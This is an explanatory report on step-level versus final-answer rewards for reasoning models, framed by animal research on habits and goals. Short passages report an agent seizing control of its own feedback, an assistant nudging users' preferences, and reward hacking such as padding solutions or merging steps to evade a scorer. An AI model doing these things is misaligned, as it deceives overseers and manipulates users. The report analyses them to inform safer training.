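# Step-level and final-answer rewards for reasoning models, and what they show about habits and goals

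## What process rewards, outcome rewards, habits and goal-directed actions are

Large language models can reason in writing before they answer a question. Developers improve that reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can reward only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or the separate steps that lead to it, which is called process supervision. Researchers have compared the two mainly by counting wrong answers and wrong steps.

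Psychologists have long studied whether an animal's behaviour stays directed at a reward or becomes a habit, which continues even when the reward has become worthless. The way the reward depends on the animal's actions helps determine which happens. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for language models, and studying the question properly requires terms from both psychology and machine learning.

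### A word problem in four steps

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. In one problem, Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning and 82 gallons yesterday evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at 3.50 dollars a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The task is to calculate her revenue. The solution has four steps, which give this morning's milk (50 gallons), the total (200 gallons), the amount sold (176 gallons) and the revenue (616 dollars).

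A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before its final answer. Each line is a step, a unit of reasoning that someone could score separately. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each step as an action, like a move in chess. The policy is the model being trained, which takes the problem and the steps so far and gives the probability of each possible next step. This scheme doesn't require arithmetic. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also counts scores for tool calls and dialogue turns as process-level feedback.

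An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the problem about Mrs. Lim's milk, it could be 1 for "616" and 0 for anything else. A process reward is a reward for an individual step. The table compares the correct solution with two invented faulty ones.

| | Correct solution | Slip at the end | Two errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 60 |
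| Step 2 | 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | 68 + 82 + 60 = 200 |
| Step 3 | 200 − 24 = 176 | 200 − 24 = 176 | 200 − 24 = 176 |
| Step 4 | 3.50 × 176 = 616 | 3.50 × 176 = 606 | 3.50 × 176 = 616 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step labels | right, right, right, right | right, right, right, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong |

The step labels follow the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their human annotators. An annotator looks for the first major mistake, which is a step that is false or that must be undone to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake is labelled right, and the mistake and every step after it are labelled wrong. Step 3 in the last column is therefore labelled wrong, even though its subtraction is correct.

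The outcome reward gives no credit for the three sound steps in the third column and full credit for the two false steps in the fourth. Real models do reach correct answers through false steps. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a problem in which Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. Their model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the correct total of 12 masks in two days. They measure how often this happens with the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

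A program can check the final answers in GSM8K because they are all whole numbers. Checking the steps is harder, so researchers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict correctness labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on final answers. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, marking each solution correct if it reached the right answer, and training a model to predict the mark. They acknowledge that this method marks a solution correct even when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. Uesato and colleagues trained one on 9,856 human step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems.

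An ORM can score every step of a solution, as a PRM does. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues makes a prediction after each step. After step 3 of the milk problem, it estimates the chance that the solution will end in 616, while their PRM estimates the chance that the first three steps are right. The two models differ in their training labels, but this distinction is becoming less clear. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM that writes a verdict on each step, but rewards it only for judging the final outcome correctly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor outcome labels.

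The literature does not always distinguish between what a reward model learned from and what the policy's reward depends on while the policy learns. An ORM that scores every step could in principle supply process rewards, and a PRM supplies something closer to an outcome reward if its scores are combined into a single number for the whole solution. The policy's own reward is what matters for the question about habits.

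### Choosing among solutions and training the policy

Reward models have two uses, which affect the policy very differently. In the first, selection, the policy writes many complete solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities their process reward model (PRM) assigns to its steps. If four steps get 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the solution scores about 0.07 and will probably rank below a solution with no weak step. Selection does not change the policy, which would write the same solutions with the same frequencies without the reward model.

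The other use is training, where the scores change the policy itself. In one procedure, Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and continued from there to the end of the solution. They then trained the policy to imitate the result. The trained policy generates solutions differently, even without a reward model.

Uesato and colleagues studied both uses. Lightman and colleagues studied only selection, and say they did not try to use reinforcement learning to improve the policy, the model that writes the solutions. If language models have habits, these would be properties of the policy, acquired under some reward scheme. An experiment that never rewards the policy therefore cannot show how step rewards affect it, though it can show how useful step labels are.

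Rewarding only the final answer is still the usual practice. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional practice as still dominated by reward models that judge final answers, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that most popular reinforcement-learning frameworks assign one reward to the entire response. PRMs are used for both purposes, as Fan and colleagues note, but policies trained mainly on step rewards are less common.

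### A rat, a lever and two tests

Suppose a hungry rat spends part of each day in a box where pressing a lever delivers food pellets. The rat soon presses steadily. It may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing produces them, or the sight of the lever in the familiar box may trigger the pressing, whatever the rat now wants. An observer can't tell which by counting presses alone, because in both cases the rat presses when it is hungry and the lever works.

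Psychologists test whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual by making its outcome less valuable or no longer dependent on it. Goal-directed actions change in response, while habits, which a situation triggers, persist through either change. These definitions are narrower than the everyday ones. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that health psychologists, for example, instead identify habits by asking people how automatic a behaviour feels. Goal-directed behaviour also needn't involve planning. A rat's lever-pressing counts as goal-directed if the rat stops when it no longer likes the food.

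An outcome devaluation test lowers an outcome's value and then measures how much an animal still performs the action that earned it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of pressing. They then made the experimental group averse to the earned food and the control group averse to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how to create such an aversion. Rats ate sucrose pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and they ate fewer and fewer pellets over several such pairings. Adams and Dickinson finally returned their rats to the lever, which now produced nothing. The rats averse to the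 earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

Both the experimental group and the control group had been ill, and both had developed an aversion to a food they knew from the experiment. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were similarly strong. General malaise or a dislike of the box should therefore have slowed both groups equally. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked, and a rat can respond to that difference only if it has stored the connection between lever and food.

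The lever must produce nothing during the test because a rat with a pure habit could otherwise press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and learn to press less. The experimenter would then wrongly call its pressing goal-directed. Psychologists therefore run the test "in extinction", that is, without further reward, so that the rat has only what it already knows. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a rat experiment in which the two versions of the test gave different results. Without reward, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one, which suggests habit. Once the experimenters restored the pellets, the averse rats pressed less, so the rewarded test alone would have made their pressing look goal-directed.

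According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), an animal reduces its unrewarded pressing only if it knows that the action produces the outcome, and can judge the outcome by its present needs and act on that judgement. If it lacks either the knowledge or this ability, it keeps pressing, so persistence has more than one possible cause. Balleine and colleagues found an example. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for a sucrose solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after their sucrose session and half six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sucrose did less of the second action than the other rats, but just as much of the first.

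In a further experiment, Balleine and colleagues let some rats taste the sucrose again after the illness, before the test, and those rats cut back on the first action too. The first action therefore need not have been a habit. Apparently the other rats had not yet learned that they disliked sucrose, or had not yet applied this to the action furthest from the reward. A devaluation test can identify a habit only if there is evidence that the animal has registered the loss of value, and with a sequence of actions that evidence may be needed for each action.

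The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the value of the outcome alone and attacks its dependence on the action. Contingency is how much the chance of reward changes when the animal acts rather than refrains:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical experiment, in which a rat that has learned to press for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. ΔP falls to zero, and a goal-directed rat presses less. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a stronger version with people who pressed keys to win coins. During training, pressing brought coins with probability 0.6 and not pressing brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but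 not pressing now brought them with probability 0.9, so ΔP became −0.3. Because pressing was as likely to bring coins as before, only people who compared it with not pressing had a reason to stop.

Outcomes continue during contingency degradation, so this test measures whether behaviour follows a new contingency as it unfolds. Devaluation is tested in extinction, when no outcomes are delivered, so it draws on earlier knowledge. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* relates the two tests to an old account of action, in which people act from a belief about what will happen and a desire for it. Contingency degradation tests the belief, and devaluation tests the desire. The two tests can give different results. In that study, one group of drug-treated rats responded to changes in the outcome's value, but their sensitivity to contingency seemed impaired.

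Failing a test of goal-directed action does not prove that a behaviour is a habit. Watson and colleagues object to treating all behaviour that is not goal-directed as habitual, because a subject may also persist because it is confused, never learned the connection between the action and its outcome, or is trying things out when the rewards stop. Habits have also been hard to induce in people experimentally, and de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to do so through extended practice.

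Reward can follow a ratio schedule or an interval schedule. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) defines a ratio schedule as one where reward depends only on the number of responses. For example, every twentieth press might earn a pellet on average, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the first press after that collects it. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* explains that, beyond a moderate rate, pressing faster earns hardly anything more on this schedule.

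Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1985 that behaviour becomes habitual when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between changes in what it does and changes in what it gets. Interval schedules make this more likely. On this view, the same lever press can be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another, depending on how each was trained.

### The question about language models

Some people who work on AI safety expect reinforcement learning to make capable models pursue goals by default. They think a model that earns reward for results in enough different situations will come to seek results, perhaps by means nobody intended. Uesato and colleagues, citing a 2022 analysis by Ajeya Cotra, mention a long-term version of this worry in which an agent gains power and takes control of its own feedback to make sure the feedback is good.

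They also give a reason to think that process supervision would help. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, the nudge may still change what they want later, but that change adds nothing to the nudge's reward, so training does not reinforce the nudge for having that effect.

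This argument concerns which behaviour earns reward, and doesn't settle whether that behaviour is habitual or goal-directed. A policy trained with step rewards could learn to write a certain kind of step because of where the step leads, which would be goal-directed, or because the problem and the preceding lines trigger it, which would be habitual. In the milk problem, all four steps share one reward when only the answer counts, but each step earns its own when the steps count. This report uses "contingency granularity" to mean the size of the unit of behaviour on which each reward depends, from a single step to a whole solution. If the way reward depends on action helps determine whether animals act from habit or pursue goals, then rewarding steps rather than answers might have a similar influence in models.

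This possibility rests on an analogy between animals and language models, which needs testing before anyone relies on it. In a rat experiment, the outcome is a food pellet, and the experimenter can devalue it by making it unappealing to the rat. A language model's reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, and there may be no reward after training ends. To devalue the outcome for a language model, an experimenter must first decide what the outcome is. It is not obvious whether that should be the correct answer, the high score, or something else that accompanied both.

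The analogy does not settle whether step rewards make behaviour more goal-directed or more habitual. A step reward depends closely on the step itself, much as food on a ratio schedule depends on lever pressing, and on Dickinson's proposal this should keep behaviour goal-directed. But the goal might only be to produce a well-rated step. Step rewards also weaken the link between a step and the final answer, so a policy could keep writing approved steps in familiar situations after they had stopped being useful, which would look like a habit with respect to the answer.

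Existing comparisons of process and outcome supervision may provide no evidence about whether a policy's behavior is habitual or goal-directed. Uesato and colleagues counted wrong answers and wrong steps. They did not test whether the policy kept behaving the same way after an outcome became less valuable or stopped depending on the policy's steps.

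## Working out what each step's reward depends on

For a rat, contingency compares pressing the lever with leaving it alone. A reasoning model always writes something next, so for a step of reasoning the natural comparison is between a correct step and a wrong one:

contingency of a step = P(reward | correct step) − P(reward | wrong step)

The value depends on the reward scheme as well as on the step, and a small invented example is enough to calculate it.

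### A solution with four steps

Suppose a model solves problems that take four steps. If every earlier step is correct, the model gets the next one right with probability 0.8. A solution without errors always ends in the right answer. A solution with at least one error ends in the right answer with probability 0.1, perhaps because a second error cancels the first.

The calculation is easiest starting from the last step. After three correct steps, a correct fourth step makes the right answer certain, while a wrong one leaves a 0.1 chance of it. If the reward depends only on the answer, the fourth step has a contingency of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The third step has a smaller contingency because the fourth may still go wrong. A correct third step leads to the right answer with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its contingency is 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72. Steps 2 and 1 are calculated in the same way.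 The last row of the table assumes a perfect checker that gives a reward of 1 for each correct step and 0 for each wrong one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer after a correct step | 0.561 | 0.676 | 0.820 | 1 |
| Chance of the right answer after a wrong step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contingency under outcome reward | 0.461 | 0.576 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
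| Contingency under a step-correctness reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under outcome reward, the contingency is smaller for earlier steps because later errors can lead to a wrong final answer even when the early steps are correct. In a 20-step solution with the same probabilities, the first step's contingency would be 0.013 under outcome reward but still 1 under the step-correctness reward.

This model reaches the right answer 46.9% of the time. It gets all four steps right 41.0% of the time (0.8⁴), and 5.9% of the time it reaches the right answer despite an error in the steps. So 12.6% of its right answers come from steps that contain an error. This percentage is the trace error, which Uesato and colleagues measured in real models.

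The contingencies in the table assume that the earlier steps were correct. After an error, the model's chance of a right answer is 0.1 whatever it writes next, so under outcome reward every later step has a contingency of zero. Under process reward, the contingency of later steps depends on the labelling rule. A checker that judges each step separately still rewards a sound subtraction after a false first line. Uesato and colleagues' rule gives no reward for any step after the first major mistake.

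Suppose that after step 2 the model adds a true but useless line, such as "We can use this total in the next step." The chance of a right answer is 0.676 with or without the line, so the line's contingency under outcome reward is zero. But if the checker gives a reward of 1 for every valid step, adding the line earns 1 more than leaving it out. A model can therefore collect reward by padding its solutions, which is one of several exploits that designers of step rewards have to prevent.

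### From one sample to the average update

Reinforcement learning turns these rewards into changes in the policy. In the simplest version, a policy-gradient method, the model writes a solution and the algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ. With an outcome reward R, the change is proportional to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is step t, sₜ is the problem together with the steps before it, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the step. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move θ to make that step more likely. The baseline b is a typical reward, so solutions that do better than usual become more likely and the others become less likely. With a separate reward rₜ for each step, and no credit for what happens later, the change is instead proportional to

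Σₜ (rₜ − bₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In the outcome version, one number multiplies every step of the solution. If a solution to the milk problem goes wrong only in its last multiplication, the update discourages the three correct lines as much as the mistake. The update often discourages correct steps in the four-step example, where about two thirds of the failed solutions begin with one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that outcome reward cannot tell good steps from bad ones. Over many samples, solutions with a correct first step earn 0.561 on average, which is 0.092 above the overall average of 0.469. Solutions with a wrong first step earn 0.1, which is 0.369 below it. The gap between the two is 0.461, exactly the first step's contingency. In general,

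E[(R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = E[(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where Q is the expected final reward after taking the step and V is the expected final reward before it. Their difference is the step's advantage. The luck in the rest of the solution averages out, and what remains is the step's own contribution. If the model chooses between one correct and one wrong version of a step, and a single parameter sets the odds, the average push towards the correct version is 0.8 × 0.2 × the contingency. That gives 0.074 for the first step and 0.144 for the fourth. (The model reaches the fourth step without an error in only 51% of its attempts, so across all attempts the two steps happen to receive the same total push.)

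Outcome reward thus scores a whole solution at once, but its average effect on each step depends on that step's contingency. Individual samples are noisy, so the algorithm needs many of them before the accidental credit and blame cancel, and more when solutions are long and early contingencies are tiny.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution the same credit when only the final answer is rewarded. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose right solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If four of eight solutions are right, the mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in the right solutions gets +1 and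 every token in the wrong ones gets −1. If only one solution is right, each of its tokens gets about +2.65 and each token in the others gets about −0.38.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. It normalises all the step scores in the group together and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If half the step labels in a group are right, a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The milk solution with a slip at the end, labelled right, right, right, wrong, then gets 2, 1, 0 and −1 for its four steps. The third step is correct but gets 0 because its score includes the −1 from the error that follows. The solution with two cancelling errors gets −4, −3, −2 and −1. Under outcome reward, its correct answer would have given every step a positive score. So even when each step has its own reward, a step's credit can also depend on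 later steps. The credit horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when the algorithm updates an earlier one.

### The process reward inside GRPO

Even with one reward per solution, GRPO can treat parts of a solution differently. Suppose five of eight solutions to the milk problem begin with the correct line "68 − 18 = 50", and four of those five reach the right answer. The other three begin with "68 − 18 = 60" and all fail. Because half of the eight solutions are right, each right solution gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The correct first line therefore receives +1 four times and −1 once, a total of +3. A process reward equal to the average result of the solutions that begin with that line, 0.8, would produce the same total. The line would get (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 in each of five solutions, and 5 × 0.6 = 3.

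Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this equality holds in general. They treat each opening stretch of text that several solutions share as a process step, and its reward is the mean outcome of those solutions. The proof works because identical tokens after identical text have the same gradient, so adding up their separate scores has the same effect as giving each of them the average.

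The proof assumes that the algorithm makes only one update for each batch of samples. With more updates, the policy drifts away from the one that generated the samples, and GRPO's limit on large changes can take effect. The proof also assumes that the loss averages over all the tokens in the group, whereas the original GRPO first averages within each solution. Sullivan and Koller note that common software already uses the token-level average.

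The hidden process reward would be trivial if solutions never began alike. To check how often they do, Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions contained process steps of this kind, as did all 1,100 groups of 36 solutions. This is a low bar, because a group qualifies if just two of its solutions share an opening word that the others lack. The share of a solution's tokens that fall in a shared beginning is more informative, and it rose sharply during training. The experiment covered only one small model and one training dataset. The "steps" are also stretches of identical wording, so two solutions that make the same inference in different words share no further steps once their wording diverges.

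Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden reward. In their example, three of six solutions share a beginning and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The solutions with the shared beginning average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so the update makes that beginning less likely even though the best solution starts that way. This effect is three times as strong because three solutions contain the beginning. They propose dividing the weight of each token by the number of solutions that share it. In one version of a toy task, where a small model had to find the best path through a tree, standard GRPO never took that path in the last 50 training steps, while the modified algorithm took it about 75% of the time. On math benchmarks, the modified algorithm did better in 15 of 20 comparisons.

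The example shows that contingency depends on the current policy. If most of a model's continuations from a promising beginning fail, that beginning currently lowers its chance of success, and outcome reward will discourage it. The theorem describes GRPO's update in different terms without adding anything to what GRPO rewards. The process reward it reveals is an estimate of the chance of a right answer.

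### Finer delivery and a new target

A progress reward equals the change a step makes in the probability of a correct final answer. In the four-step example, that probability starts at 0.469 and rises with each correct step to 0.561, 0.676, 0.82 and 1, so the four steps receive about 0.092, 0.115, 0.144 and 0.18. A wrong step lowers the probability to 0.1, so a wrong first step receives 0.1 − 0.469 = −0.369 and a wrong fourth step receives 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72. The difference between a correct and a wrong step is 0.461 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 4, the same as under outcome reward. The useless line receives zero because it doesn't change the probability.

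A progress reward changes when the reward arrives and how noisy it is. If the model makes an error at step 2 and then reaches the right answer by luck, the error still receives −0.461, and the jump from 0.1 to 1 is rewarded at the end. An algorithm that credits each step only with its own reward will discourage the error every time, whereas outcome reward would have encouraged it in this sample. Averaged over samples, both rewards favour the same steps, because only the final answer matters.

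A step-correctness reward depends on whether a step is valid, so a valid line earns reward even if it does nothing for the answer, and a false line earns none even if it does no harm. Human approval is further removed from progress toward the answer. Suppose a grader approves 95% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones. Approval then has a contingency of 0.65 on correctness at every position, regardless of what the step does for the answer. If a confident tone wins approval without affecting the answer, the approval score has a positive contingency on tone, while a progress reward has none.

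The new target may well be better. Someone who has to rely on the reasoning as well as the answer has good reason to penalise the 12.6% of right answers whose reasoning contains an error. But an experiment that replaces answer checking with human step labels changes both how often the reward arrives and what it depends on, so a difference between the resulting policies could come from either change. The two need to be kept apart when studying habits and goals, because the closest thing to the rat's food pellet is still the right answer under a progress reward, but could be the approved step under an approval score.

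There is an older result about which extra payments leave the target alone. Reinforcement-learning researchers often add rewards along the way to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In a well-known case, a learner that earned reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop and collected the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to payments that do not have the form

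F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to every situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. For a solution of limited length, γ can be 1. The extra rewards then add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If all finished solutions have a potential of zero, this total is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. A cyclist who rides in a loop loses the reward earned by approaching the goal when riding away from it again. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

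The progress reward passes this test because it equals the outcome reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is the current chance of a right answer. A step-correctness reward fails. If the potential were the number of correct steps so far, shaping would subtract at the end everything it had added for correct steps, because the potential has to return to zero when the solution ends. A step-correctness reward never makes that subtraction, so a longer solution with more correct steps gets a higher total reward.

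The guarantee covers the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of that. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential, at least for algorithms that store an estimate of how good each action is. Language models trained by policy gradients do not store such estimates, so the equivalence does not apply to them directly. It does suggest that delivering reward in finer steps could change which policy a model has learned after limited training, even when the best policy stays the same.

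### Whether step rewards contain more information

A progress reward requires an estimate of the chance of success, and this chance depends on who finishes the solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not be the policy in training. Take any policy μ and pay each step its advantage under μ, meaning the improvement it brings in the expected final reward if μ takes over from there. The total that a policy π can expect to earn is then

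(expected final reward of π) − (expected final reward of μ)

The second term does not depend on π, so whichever policy maximizes the total of these step rewards also maximizes the final reward. Imperfect estimates of the advantage reduce the final reward only slightly if their errors are small in the situations that policies actually reach.

It matters that each step is rewarded for the change it makes in the chance of success. Some methods instead reward each step with the chance of success after it, and Jia and colleagues construct a case where this fails. A learner first chooses between two branches. The first branch offers a final reward of 1 or 0, and the second offers 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ always picks the worse reward within a branch, so entering the first branch has a value of 0 and entering the second has a value of 1/2. A learner that receives these values as rewards and then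 picks the better final reward gets 0 + 1 = 1 in the first branch and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 in the second. It therefore prefers the second branch and ends up with a final reward of 2/3 when it could have had 1. With advantages, the totals are 1 and 2/3, so it correctly chooses the first branch. Using values as rewards counts the promise of the second branch twice. For the same reason, it would give the useless line in the four-step example a reward of 0.676, even though that line leaves the chance of success unchanged.

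Their main theorem asks how much harder it is to learn from totals than from step rewards. Imagine a fixed collection of n solutions, each with only its total reward. Jia and colleagues fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then hand these reconstructed step rewards to an algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reconstructed rewards misjudge the value of a policy by no more than a constant times

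H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The error shrinks as data accumulates, and it grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. On this basis they argue that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely reason is a limitation of current algorithms and not a shortage of information in outcome rewards.

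The important assumption concerns C, which measures coverage. C is the largest ratio between how often the evaluated policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data-collecting policy did. Suppose the old policy chose randomly between two moves at each of ten steps, and a new policy always takes the first. If the situation at each step is the same whatever came before, as it might be for a robot that returns to the same position, each action is only twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2, even though the complete sequence of ten first moves is 1,024 times as common. The theorem requires only the smaller ratio, which is surprising because one might expect learning from totals to require coverage of complete sequences. This is enough because many different routes pass through the same situation. If the fitted rewards were too high before that situation and too low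 after it, the errors might cancel along one route, but they would not keep cancelling when other beginnings led to the same endings.

For a language model that writes token by token, the situation includes everything it has written so far, so different routes no longer lead to the same situation. After nine first moves, the tenth occurs in a situation that the old policy reached only once in 512 attempts, and C rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, coverage of single actions is essentially coverage of whole sequences. The theorem still holds, but its bound is much weaker for these models than the headline result suggests, unless something like a summary of the reasoning so far can replace the full text.

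The theorem also assumes that both forms of supervision give the same underlying reward, one step by step and the other as a total. This holds for a progress reward, because its step values add up to the outcome reward minus a constant. The assumption fails when comparing answer checking with human step labels. In the milk solution with two cancelling errors, the four labels add up to 0 but the answer gets a reward of 1, so a learner could not reconstruct the labels from any amount of data on final answers.

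## Deciding how step scores are made and paid out in training

A developer who wants to reward steps must decide what counts as a step, how to score it, how to turn the scores into reward, and how much of that reward to credit to earlier steps. Researchers call a system process-supervised regardless of these choices, so readers can learn little from the name about what the policy's reward depends on.

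### The size of a step

The smallest unit researchers score is a single token. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the probability a model assigns to a token after reinforcement learning by the probability a reference model, such as its earlier version, assigns to it. The token's score is the logarithm of this ratio. If training raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Oh and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to the token's advantage if the trained model is the best possible policy for a reward that includes a penalty for departing from the reference model. Real models fall short of that, so the score partly measures whatever training happened to reinforce. Oh and colleagues use the scores to choose among finished attempts and to locate errors, but do not train a policy on them.

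In mathematics, a step is usually a line or a short paragraph. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start a new step at every blank line. This is convenient, but the policy writes the blank lines, so it can change how many of its steps are scored. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe a model that did this. One version of their algorithm compared step rewards with an average from other solutions to the same problem, in a way that penalised solutions with many steps. The model eventually wrote its whole solution as one extremely long step, so the PRM had no separate steps to judge. Some methods make the boundaries less arbitrary. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists two that merge neighbouring steps and one that places boundaries according to the model's confidence.

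Steps have more natural boundaries in an agent, a language model that acts through tools, because each tool call returns a result and can count as a step. A larger unit is the milestone, a change in the environment that completes part of the task. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, tested milestones in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where a program can detect that the agent has picked up or heated an object. The action that reaches a milestone earns the full reward, and each earlier action on the way there earns 5% less than the next, so the first of five actions gets 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the reward for the last. Actions after the last milestone reached earn no milestone reward.

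A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 92.9% of the long tasks after this training, compared with 53.5% after GRPO with a single reward per attempt. Another method, which compares actions taken in the same situation across different attempts, reached 79.5% without milestones, so milestones do not account for the whole gap.

A program can check the change that earns a milestone reward, but rewarding a line of reasoning requires an assessment of the text, which can come from several sources.

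### Where the scores come from

When a PRM trained on human labels scores the steps, the policy's reward reflects correctness only as far as the PRM reproduces the annotators' judgement. The policy may also write text unlike anything they labelled, and the PRM has to judge that too. For some kinds of reasoning, formal verification tools can label the steps instead of annotators. Zheng and colleagues describe a method called FOVER that does this.

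*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without annotators. In the version described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a second model, the completer, continues the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. The label therefore depends on whether the completer can still succeed rather than on whether the step is true. In the four-step example, a wrong step leaves a 0.1 chance of a right answer. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, so more than half of the wrong steps would be labeled "correct". A strong completer would mislabel even more of them if it can recover from errors that the policy cannot. The labels can still be useful. With *Math-Shepherd* scores as step rewards, reinforcement learning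 raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

A developer can also reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends this, and argues that a separate "prover" policy should supply the estimates, so that the reward depends on how much a step helps the prover. The 20-step version of the earlier example suggests why. A correct first step improves the policy's own chance of a right answer by only 0.013. If a prover that gets each step right with probability 0.95 takes over after the first step, the difference is 0.9 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.34, which is much easier to detect. A prover that repaired nearly every error would be useless, because a wrong step would hardly lower its chance of success.

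Jia, Fang and colleagues learn step scores from final answers alone. After each step, their model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average of these estimates must predict whether the final answer is wrong:

predicted chance of a wrong answer = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ / α)

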